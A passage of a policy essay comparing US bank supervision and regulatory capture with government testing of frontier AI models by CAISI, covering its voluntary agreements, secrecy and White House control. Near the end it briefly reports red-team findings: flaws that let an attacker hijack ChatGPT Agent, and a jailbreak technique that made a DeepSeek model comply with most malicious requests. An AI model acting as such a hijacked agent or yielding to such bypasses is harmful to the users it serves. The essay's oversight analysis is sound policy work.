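Broader studies are more encouraging than the post-mortems. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used records of how Fed supervisors spent their time, and found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district received more hours than their size and riskiness would explain. To separate the effect of attention from the effect of size, they compared these banks with banks of the same size that ranked much lower in other districts. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or make lower profits.

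In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved its office from Arkansas to Texas and lost many of its examiners. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the associations it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones in other regions. This is strong evidence that examination restrains risk, because the move wasn't a response to anything the associations had done.

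Stricter supervision does not necessarily reduce lending. When Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, the lenient agency that Countrywide had chosen, the banks it had supervised moved to stricter supervisors. João Granja and Christian Leuz found that these banks increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%. The researchers think lending rose because the new supervisors made the banks correct poor management.

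Tarullo accepts that supervision has made banks safer on the whole, but he doubts whether it is strong enough to deal with serious dangers at banks that comply with the formal rules, as SVB mostly did. He also quotes Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026), who used confidential bank data and found that examiners become more permissive in good times, when risks tend to build up, and stricter after a crisis.

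### The dispute over "material financial risk"

Since 2025 the agencies have responded to SVB and to years of complaints from banks by narrowing what examiners may formally criticise. Under a joint rule that the OCC and FDIC issued on 27 August 2026, and which took effect on 2 November, examiners may issue an MRA on only two grounds. One is a violation of a banking law. The other is an imprudent practice that threatens the deposit insurance fund, or that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to under current or foreseeable conditions. The standard is higher for an enforcement order over an unsafe practice, where future harm must be "likely".

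A problem that isn't serious enough to meet the test for a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) becomes a supervisory observation, which managers don't have to show to the board. Examiners cannot turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it for years, but they can if circumstances change and the problem then meets the test. Even if it remains an observation, they can consider the underlying weakness when they rate the bank.

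The case for the rule is that examiners had been spending too much effort on paperwork. Asking for a better-written policy gives managers something to do but may not make the bank safer. The OCC and FDIC also complained that examiners often left MRAs open after the bank had fixed the problem, which made it harder for directors to see what was urgent. The OCC expects the change to save banks more than $100 million a year. SVB's failure supports part of this argument. Tarullo himself says the bank's examiners focused too much on how it managed liquidity and not enough on how little it had.

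Tarullo nonetheless calls the focus on material financial risks "badly misguided". A bank's reported finances can look healthy while its risk models are wrong or its lending standards are slipping, and examiners are supposed to notice these problems before they lead to losses. Some commenters on the proposal similarly argued that if examiners have to wait until serious harm is likely, they may be too late to prevent it. Tarullo concedes that examiners sometimes issue MRAs over small matters or insist that every bank follow the same "best practice".

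The OCC and FDIC reply that their new test for MRAs could have caught SVB's problems. They argue that throughout 2022, examiners could reasonably have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates and issued an MRA about the bank's exposure to it. They are probably right, but SVB's examiners already had the power to issue such a finding and took until November to issue a narrower one. The new rule doesn't make hesitant examiners more willing to act. It also requires "objective facts and sound reasoning" for each finding, which is a sensible standard but gives banks one more thing to dispute.

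Examiners would probably find it harder to issue the May 2022 findings on SVB's board and internal audit now, because they would have to connect each weakness to a financial loss. The two agencies acknowledge that the rule could delay the discovery of some risks, though they think this unlikely. Anyone who writes rules for AI testers will face the same choice. If testers could formally object only to dangerous abilities that a model had demonstrated, they could not object that a developer's own safety tests were badly designed, even though that objection might be the best early warning available.

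The Fed did not join the rule. Its staff apply a similar standard under the operating principles of October 2025, which the Fed has since revised, most recently on 24 September 2026. The Federal Reserve's original *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* told examiners to pass a material risk up the chain of command if existing tools could not deal with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) points out that such changes can take effect without formal rulemaking. A later vice chair could reverse them just as quickly.

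The Fed has also finalized changes to its ratings for large bank groups. A group can now count as "well managed" even if examiners rate its governance deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. SVB's parent company had roughly that combination of ratings in August 2022.

Other parts of the programme were still proposals when the OCC and FDIC published their rule, including a revision of the CAMELS ratings and a new appeals process at the OCC. The FDIC had already adopted new appeals guidelines in January. In March, the agencies had also proposed making more banks count falling bond prices against their capital. That would close the loophole SVB used, without relying on an examiner to notice the problem.

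The FDIC is reviewing findings made under its older categories. It will relabel some as MRAs and close the rest, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that the rule will achieve much unless examiners' attitudes also change.

Those attitudes will depend partly on politics. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC, though perhaps not to the Fed. Presidents usually benefit from easy lending in the short term and may have left office before the losses appear. An agency head whom the president can dismiss at will has more reason to go along with a president who wants easy lending.

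### Owner, deadline and consequence

SVB's examiners had written down much of what was wrong at the bank, but no specific consequence was required if the bank didn't fix it. A finding needs an owner, a deadline and a stated consequence. If a tester finds that a model's filters let through instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, the finding should name the executive who must fix the filters and give the date of the retest. It should also state what happens if the filters fail again, such as a delay to the release.

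In 2024 the Government Accountability Office urged the Fed to adopt clearer criteria for moving from a finding to stronger action. Examiners also need named officials to review their requests and a date by which those officials must decide, as Tarullo proposes. He expects this to help only a little, since a deadline won't make an examiner notice a danger that nobody has thought of.

Tarullo's more ambitious proposal is to have an AI model, which has no career to protect, search bank data for dangers and put them on the examiners' agenda. Examiners would record what they did about each warning, and their superiors would record whether they agreed. He notes that the agencies could start keeping such records of their decisions now. An inspector general could then establish who had stopped a finding from going further, which the SVB reports mostly could not do.

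Banking law already has one model for a stated consequence. Under section 1831p-1, an agency can require a bank that falls short of certain safety standards to submit a plan to fix the problem. If the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the agency must order it to correct the deficiency. That failure is sufficient grounds for the order, so examiners don't have to prove again that the bank is unsafe.

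That would suit AI better than the automatic capital triggers in section 1831o, which depend on an agreed measure of danger and failed at SVB because the measure was misleading. But if testers know that a written finding could automatically delay a valuable release, they may raise the problem in conversation instead, leaving no record. A milder first consequence would reduce that temptation. For example, a missed deadline could require a named senior official to decide within days whether to delay the release and explain the decision in writing.

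## The New York Fed and the OCC: examiners too close to banks

A deadline for fixing a problem is no use if the examiner never records the problem, or if a manager removes it from the letter to the bank. Both are more likely when examiners have worked with the same bankers for years, as some have at the largest American banks.

### How a dedicated team works

In early 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervised 12 of the 16 companies that the Fed considered the largest and most complex. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this supervision using the New York Fed's internal staffing records. Each company had its own team, which in 2014 had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12. An average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as liquidity, worked alongside each team. The head of the team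 dealt with the company's chief executive and directors, while other members met the chief financial officer and the heads of the main businesses.

These examiners spend much of their time in meetings and reading the bank's internal reports. They may ask several managers the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. Formal examinations are a small part of the job. In 2014, the equivalent of only 25 of 189 full-time staff worked on examinations of individual firms, and 30 worked on reviews that covered several firms at once.

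A team that knows a bank this well can notice when a report omits a figure it usually includes, or learn which manager is worried. But it relies on the bank's managers to explain what it sees, and it has to keep working with them after criticising them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) describes a danger called cultural capture, in which examiners come to share the values of the people they examine. Examiners may also avoid decisions that would damage a working relationship, and both problems can arise without a bribe or a job offer.

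Confidential information can also leak from a supervisor through personal ties. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* mentions a former Goldman Sachs employee who admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed.

### The Beim report

In 2009 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. According to Common Dreams (2014), Beim's 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. Managers decided by consensus, and layers of vetting weakened examiners' findings. Some people told Beim that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been slow to look for problems or follow them up.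 One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture.

Beim relied on what staff told him after the crisis, when it was easier to see which warnings had mattered. Even so, the New York Fed itself had commissioned the review and had little reason to want such unflattering findings. Much of what Beim described happened inside the Fed, where an examiner who wanted to be strict with a bank first had to persuade several layers of managers.

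The New York Fed reorganised its supervisors in 2011, partly to help them better understand how banks made money. Eisenbach and colleagues show that after the reorganisation, the share of risk specialists who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one company rose from under 5% to over 30%. The specialists probably learned more about their banks, but more of them also had a long-term relationship to protect.

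### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked for several large banks, joined the New York Fed as a senior examiner on 31 October 2011. According to the district court's opinion in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), her supervisor assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs's policy on conflicts of interest and its role in several transactions. The Fed expected a bank of Goldman's size to have a company-wide policy. ProPublica's *NY Fed Fired Examiner Who Took on Goldman* reported that Goldman instead had a patchwork of policies, which Segarra concluded fell short.

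Other examiners at first agreed with Segarra that Goldman's procedures were inadequate, and in March 2012 a group of them voted to lower one of the bank's confidential ratings, according to Truthdig's *Regulator Says She Was Fired for Not Covering Up Goldman Sachs’ Conflicts*. The New York Fed dismissed her that May, after seven months in the job.

In 2013 she sued the New York Fed and three of its employees, alleging that they had obstructed her examination and pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance. It also asked the judge to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information. The judge refused because the complaint was already on several websites, Truthdig reported in *Documents to Remain Open in Examiner’s Lawsuit Against Fed*.

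Segarra had secretly recorded many of her meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014. In one excerpt, a senior official on the Goldman team urges her to drop her view that the bank had no proper policy, and she declines. The recordings are good evidence that her superiors wanted a milder conclusion, but weaker evidence of why, because a manager who thought she was wrong might have said much the same.

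Dudley gave the Fed's fullest explanation to a Senate subcommittee that November. He said a committee including senior Fed officials had compared Goldman with other large banks and overturned Segarra's finding, according to ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman*. Such a comparison can correct an examiner who has seen only one bank. But The Washington Times (2014) reported that regulators had found detailed policies at rivals such as Barclays and Morgan Stanley, so the comparison doesn't obviously favor Goldman.

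A former member of the Goldman team defended a different view of the job in a speech published in Duke University's *Carmen Segarra and Competing Visions of Bank Supervision* (2016). The speaker argued that the public's idea of bank supervision, shaped partly by the media, differs from what supervisors of large banks do, and that this gap could damage the agencies' credibility.

The courts never decided whether Segarra was right about Goldman or why she lost her job. The district court dismissed her suit in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on protects people who report a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance on conflicts was neither. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claims against the three employees because she hadn't plausibly shown that they were performing a service for the FDIC, as the statute required, according to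 Justia's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015).

### What GAO found at the OCC

GAO examined the OCC more systematically. It interviewed 69 people from the division that supervises the largest national banks and read the papers from three examinations. About 720 examiners in that division covered 20 banks.

In two of the three cases, examiners had proposed MRAs that never appeared in the final letter to the bank. There may have been good reasons to drop them. In one case, the bank had started to deal with the problem and another regulator was planning to review it. But the files didn't show how either team had reached its decision. OCC policy also required staff to delete earlier drafts. One final letter was the ninth version, and the previous eight were gone, so nobody could check whether a manager had corrected a mistake or protected the bank.

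Conversations with banks also left few records. Almost half of the staff GAO interviewed said their teams held an informal meeting with the bank before the formal closing meeting, and six said what they heard there could affect their findings. These meetings are a sensible way to catch errors, but they also give bankers a chance to talk examiners out of a finding. Some bankers have a personal incentive to do so because they receive bonuses if the OCC takes no supervisory action. Bankers also sometimes bypassed the examiners and spoke to OCC executives, who did not have to record the conversation.

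The OCC judged its own risk of capture mainly by the tone of its press coverage and by whether staff had changed banks on schedule. Neither measure would have revealed a finding that disappeared between drafts. The three files show that the OCC would have struggled to detect capture if it had occurred, but they are too few to establish how often findings disappeared. GAO did not show that any bank had captured its examiners.

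The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations. It argued, for instance, that writing up internal discussions would leave less time for examining banks. By October 2022, however, it had changed the form on which examiners record their conclusions, so that they must explain why a proposed MRA was not in the final letter. GAO now counts seven recommendations as implemented. One of the seven was to keep drafts, but GAO describes changes only to the form and to documentation standards, and does not mention a rule against deleting drafts.

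Two recommendations remained open in GAO's latest update. The OCC refused to track informal recommendations, which probably matters more now that the joint rule of November 2026 leaves more problems to informal comments. The OCC had also delayed a project to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns staff to examinations.

### What the studies of capture measure

It is hard to compare strict and lenient regulators because a risky bank may choose the lenient one, as Countrywide did. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law that made state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, normally every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determined which examiners came, regardless of the bank's condition, so the researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are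 State Regulators Too Lax?*, they studied banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which probably depends most on judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures.

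This is strong evidence that the choice of examiner affects the result, at least at smaller banks. The reasons for the difference are less certain, because the researchers had to compare states that differ in many ways. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests they were trying to protect the local economy. They were also more lenient where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the explanation that examiners were corrupt, including that they were influenced by the promise of future jobs. The 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues had attributed some of the difference to capture by local interests. They later changed that interpretation, but the main result held.

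Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators (Cochrane 2014) to study moves between regulation and the private sector. More examiners left when enforcement was intense, although the number joining rose by more. If banks rewarded lenient examiners with jobs, departures should rise when enforcement is light. The researchers think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire examiners because they understand the rules.

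That is evidence against a general trade in favours, but it can't rule out private deals. Intense enforcement makes former examiners more useful to banks, so departures could rise even if some examiners had earned their jobs by being lenient. Such a deal might begin with a personal contact. GAO found that of 86 OCC employees who left for banks and related companies between 2015 and 2017, 59 had heard about the job through a personal connection or an approach from the bank. The OCC reviewed the past work of some who had recently examined their new employers, and one of its 16 reviews found a possible ethics violation.

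Segarra had come from the banking industry, yet she was the examiner who insisted on the finding, so her case doesn't fit a simple revolving-door story either. Her experience and the Beim report both suggest that fear of their own managers can influence examiners more than the hope of a job at a bank.

### Remedies and their costs

Rotation moves examiners to another bank before they grow too comfortable. The Fed requires the heads of its large-bank teams to move at least every five years, with occasional extensions, and at the New York Fed they stayed 2.3 years on average. The OCC's rules in 2018 were looser. The lead examiner at each large bank had to leave after five years, but the managers below could stay for ten and then take charge of a different risk at the same bank. Most other staff had no limit because a union agreement covered them.

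When an examiner moves, the agency loses some knowledge of the bank, and for a while the new examiner has to rely on the bank's explanations. The benefit of moving examiners is hard to isolate. SVB's new examiners found problems quickly, but they were also applying stricter standards.

Examiners who work off-site keep their access to a bank but have some distance from its staff. Examiners at the New York Fed used to spend about 90% of their hours on bank premises. By 2014 this had fallen to about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving its teams permanently to its own offices. Examiners could now read most internal reports remotely and would find it easier to compare notes with teams examining other banks, but they would have fewer chance conversations with bank staff. The OCC had begun a similar move, but in 2017 Comptroller Joseph Otting cancelled it as impractical. GAO found that the OCC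 had not formally analysed how the decision would affect the risk of capture.

Cooling-off periods make it harder for a bank to reward an examiner with a job. Under section 1820(k) of title 12, a senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job cannot accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former chair of the FDIC, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had overseen. A bank can wait out a one-year ban, but a longer one would discourage more people from becoming examiners.

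Regulators already struggle to keep staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of people who began working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that restrictions on moving between regulators and banks could make recruitment even harder.

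Rules on loans, gifts and shares require fewer resources. Federal law makes it a crime for examiners to accept gifts from banks they examine. OCC employees, their spouses and their young children generally may not own bank shares. An examiner who takes out a new home loan from a bank may not work on that bank, and an examiner hired from a bank may not work on it for two years. These rules prevent the crudest inducements if enforced. The Fed's scheduling software warns managers about conflicts, but GAO found that the OCC relied on employees to report them. The rules do little about the deference that Beim described, which didn't depend on gifts.

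Reviewing one issue across many banks makes an unusually weak bank easier to spot and reduces the influence of an examiner who has grown close to one bank. But it takes staff away from studying each bank in depth, and it lets officials who know less about a bank overrule the person who examined it, which may have happened to Segarra. If every bank has the same weakness, the comparison will make that weakness look normal.

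A second agency can notice what the first has missed or excused, though some work is duplicated. How they share the work matters a lot. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was more lenient when state and federal examiners took turns than when both examined a bank in every cycle. Two agencies can also hinder each other. Congressional investigators blamed the failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, mainly on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC.

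Recording dissent makes it harder to suppress a finding unnoticed. GAO found that one regional Reserve Bank sent a note-taker to the meetings where staff vetted findings, to record any changes and disagreements. OCC examiners can take a disagreement to the agency's ombudsman, though not anonymously. Writing disagreements down takes time and may lead staff to hold some frank discussions off the record. A manager can still overrule an examiner, but an investigator can later see who did it and why. In Segarra's case, outsiders had to work that out largely from secret recordings. This evidence doesn't measure how much recording dissent changes what examiners find.

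### Five developers and very few testers

Wills recommends several of these remedies for an AI supervisor, but some would work less well in AI than in banking. Only about five developers make the most capable models, and they can pay the few people qualified to test those models far more than a government can.

Cooling-off periods would be the hardest safeguard to apply to AI testers. A bank examiner who can't join one bank for a year can still join any of more than a thousand others, but a tester who had worked on every leading model would be barred from all the obvious employers at once. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. Because there are so few testers, the government could afford to pay their salaries during the ban, but that would still be far less than a developer would offer.

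Rotation is also much less effective here, because testers who moved from one developer to another would know people at all five within a few years. If only one tester understood biological weapons, that person would have to test every developer's models anyway. It would be more practical to rotate the official who leads the work on each developer and let specialists serve all the teams.

Bans on owning shares should carry over to AI testers, though recruits may hold private-company shares that are hard to sell. Recusal is more awkward, because a tester who came from one of the five companies would have to stay away from a fifth of the work and might be the only person able to do it. Recusal is still a far milder precaution than forcing someone out over a past job, as the White House did with Collin Burns at CAISI.

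Much model testing already happens off-site. Testers can query a model from their own offices, and would need to visit the developer mainly to interview staff or read documents that it won't send out. Short visits by people from several teams would get most of that information without stationing anyone there permanently.

Comparing models on one ability is easier than comparing banks, because testers can give every model the same tasks. With only five developers, though, testers should judge the results against a fixed standard of danger. Otherwise, a risky model would pass if its competitors were just as risky.

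A second testing body would add little if it hired from the same small group of people and relied on the same test results as the first. It would be more useful if it had its own experts and tested each model at the same time as the first body. The study of state and federal bank examiners suggests that having the two bodies take turns would be a poor way to save money.

Recording dissent is the safeguard that depends least on how many developers there are or what they pay. Each tester could record a conclusion before a finding goes to the developer, and any manager who changed it would have to sign an explanation. An inspector outside the agency could then read both versions. This would expose interference from political superiors as well as from the company. In a very small team, however, everyone would know who had dissented, so testers would need legal protection against dismissal. That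 protection would have to cover reports that a developer had broken voluntary guidelines, because a law like the one Segarra relied on would not protect them.

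## The US testing agreements with AI developers

Five American developers have agreed to let CAISI's testers see their unreleased models, though no statute requires them to. Congress had not passed a law establishing the centre by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although some members had drafted one. CAISI's access therefore depends on its agreement with each company, and the government has not published these agreements.

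### Three rounds of signing

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, about six months after the centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements built on President Biden's executive order on AI but remained in place after President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

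In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security". He kept the testing, though, and SSTI, which follows technology policy, listed "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's duties.

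Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not explain what had changed. The stated aims had shifted. In 2024 NIST wrote about researching safety risks and ways to reduce them, and in 2026 it added that the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five companies.

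Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. A company in that position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with other parts of the government, so a "voluntary" agreement may still be risky to refuse.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the details of the three new agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link to the announcement first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's site. The department gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Testing continued after the details were removed.

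### What kind of contract

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and the 2026 ones "agreements". It did not name the law under which CAISI signed them. A spokesperson refused to share the 2024 texts because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

One plausible legal basis is section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies. In a CRADA, the laboratory provides staff, services or equipment, but no money, for specified research that fits its mission. The company contributes its own resources, which may include money. An agreement in which OpenAI supplies a model and CAISI supplies testers could meet that definition, whatever it is called. But agencies also sign nonbinding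 memoranda that record what both sides intend, and we would need the texts of the testing agreements to tell which kind they are.

Whether an agreement is a CRADA affects what CAISI must keep secret. Under section 3710a, a laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner, and this protection has no time limit. A description of how a company trained its model would probably qualify. The company would have much the same protection without a CRADA, because the fourth exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold the same kinds of information. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

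The fourth exemption may not cover CAISI's own results, because it applies to information that the government obtains from someone else, and federal employees produce these scores themselves. Section 3710a fills this gap by letting a laboratory's director protect results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. An agency can extend the period to as much as 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that might need longer protection before anyone can sell it. Without a CRADA, CAISI would need another ground for withholding a result, such as classifying it for national security.

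FOIA's eighth exemption protects a bank examination report whether or not it has commercial value. Protection for a CRADA's results is optional, since the law provides only that the director "may" grant it. If these agreements are CRADAs, CAISI can generally publish its scores unless they would reveal a company's secrets or the contract forbids it.

Section 3710a contains no rule about who can end an agreement, so that depends on the contract. A developer that stopped sending models would break no statute, whatever notice the contract requires. The government's political leaders can intervene at the start, because the section allows the head of an agency to reserve 30 days in which to reject an agreement or demand changes, as long as the laboratory's director receives a written explanation.

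The same law would let CAISI accept money from a developer and use it to hire staff for the joint work. There is no sign that it has done so, but if it did, testers' jobs could depend directly on a company they were judging.

Several of the terms that matter most remain unpublished:

- how long before release a developer must hand over a model, and in which versions
- whether testers may read the developer's internal test reports or interview its staff
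- whether the developer can review, edit or veto what CAISI publishes
- which other agencies receive the results, and what they may use them for
- how either side can end the agreement

### What the testing has involved

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST hasn't listed them or disclosed how many took place before the models were released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which suits weapons research but could make problems harder to fix, because a developer's staff may learn that their model gave dangerous help but not be cleared to read the exchange.

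Experts from elsewhere in government can join the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes to study AI and national security. This gives CAISI access to specialists it could not afford to employ, but it also means that agencies with their own uses for a powerful model may take part in judging it.

The early joint reports with Britain's AISI show the testing method most clearly. In December 2024 the two institutes published their pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They tested its biology, software development and cyber skills and compared it with earlier models. o1 solved 45% of 40 public cyber challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system, while the best earlier model solved 35%. The institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were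 limited. The gap is only four puzzles, and some solutions may have been in the training data because the challenges were public. The result is fair evidence that o1 was somewhat better than the earlier models at this kind of puzzle, but it doesn't establish how much o1 would help a real attacker.

There is better evidence that testing has improved products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) points to security improvements that both companies made after CAISI and AISI tested their systems. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the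 flaws within one business day. These successes are not a fair sample of CAISI's work, because the companies chose to publish them.

None of this shows that CAISI's findings have delayed or blocked a release. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before. Transformer reported that the results had little influence on the decision. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, in the safety documents for those models and GPT-5.6, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI might have found problems that were classified or that the companies did not mention, though a developer that wanted to please the American government would have had good reason to credit CAISI.

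CAISI's published work on Chinese models is easier to assess. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so CAISI didn't need an agreement to evaluate them and didn't risk losing access if the company disliked the results.

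### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

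White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". Her statement doesn't explain why the reports had to stop. The Journal linked the decision to fears that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a reasonable argument for withholding some results, since attackers could learn from a public report which model is unusually good at finding software flaws. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details and publish the rest.

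Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for roughly this in *CAISI Letter* (2026) later that month. He supported the intelligence agencies' new role but wanted CAISI's research published "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's story, which may be because it values a credible second opinion or because it prefers voluntary testing to binding rules.

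The halt seems to affect only the reports that depend on developers' cooperation, which are those on leading American models. Since June, NIST has posted material on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The centre is also inviting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do a task they would otherwise struggle with.

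The lack of published evaluations is the more serious loss for anyone trying to judge CAISI's independence. A developer can still announce that CAISI tested its model, but customers cannot learn what the testers thought of it. If a superior softened a finding, outside researchers would have no published method or score to compare it with.

### A new name and new bosses

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name did not by itself change how anyone tests a model, and the changes in who runs the centre matter much more.

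Collin Burns was director for four days in April 2026 before the White House forced him out over his past at Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Giving up shares is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, so his removal suggests that following the rules won't protect a tester whose former employer is out of favour.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department promised a new director within weeks and meanwhile put the centre under Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than a month. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

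The White House was gaining influence over the centre in the same period. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. Budd's letter fits this account, since he addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, who was formally in charge.

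The Associated Press's November story about informal reporting to a White House office relied on two former government officials who knew about the discussions, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The Information's account came from serving officials, so the two reports support each other on the main point, but neither includes a written order. An informal arrangement may not produce one, which would make it hard for an inspector general or a congressional committee to establish later who had told the testers what to do.

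A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said instead that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

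Some people outside government also see advantages, because testers close to the president might get more attention and money. The events of June lend this some support, since officials close to Trump decided what to do about Mythos and Fable while CAISI had little involvement. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though nobody has produced evidence that this has happened. But a team that depends on White House attention for its influence is in a weak position to deliver results the White House won't like.

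### What a bank examiner has and a CAISI tester lacks

Suppose a CAISI tester gets useful instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen from a model without safeguards, and asks the developer whether its own staff saw the same thing. The developer can legally decline to respond, unless an unpublished term of the agreement requires an answer. Lying would risk prosecution, because a general federal law makes it a crime to deceive government officials about something important to their work. An OCC examiner who wanted similar information about a loan, by contrast, could question the responsible manager under oath and demand the file.

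The centre's superiors can then block the finding. The Commerce Secretary can read a CAISI finding, ask for changes or shelve it, because no law limits the Secretary's power over CAISI in the way that one limits the Treasury Secretary's power over the OCC. The secrecy rules for bank examinations don't apply either, so a developer that dislikes a finding can generally take it straight to the White House unless its contract or classification prevents that.

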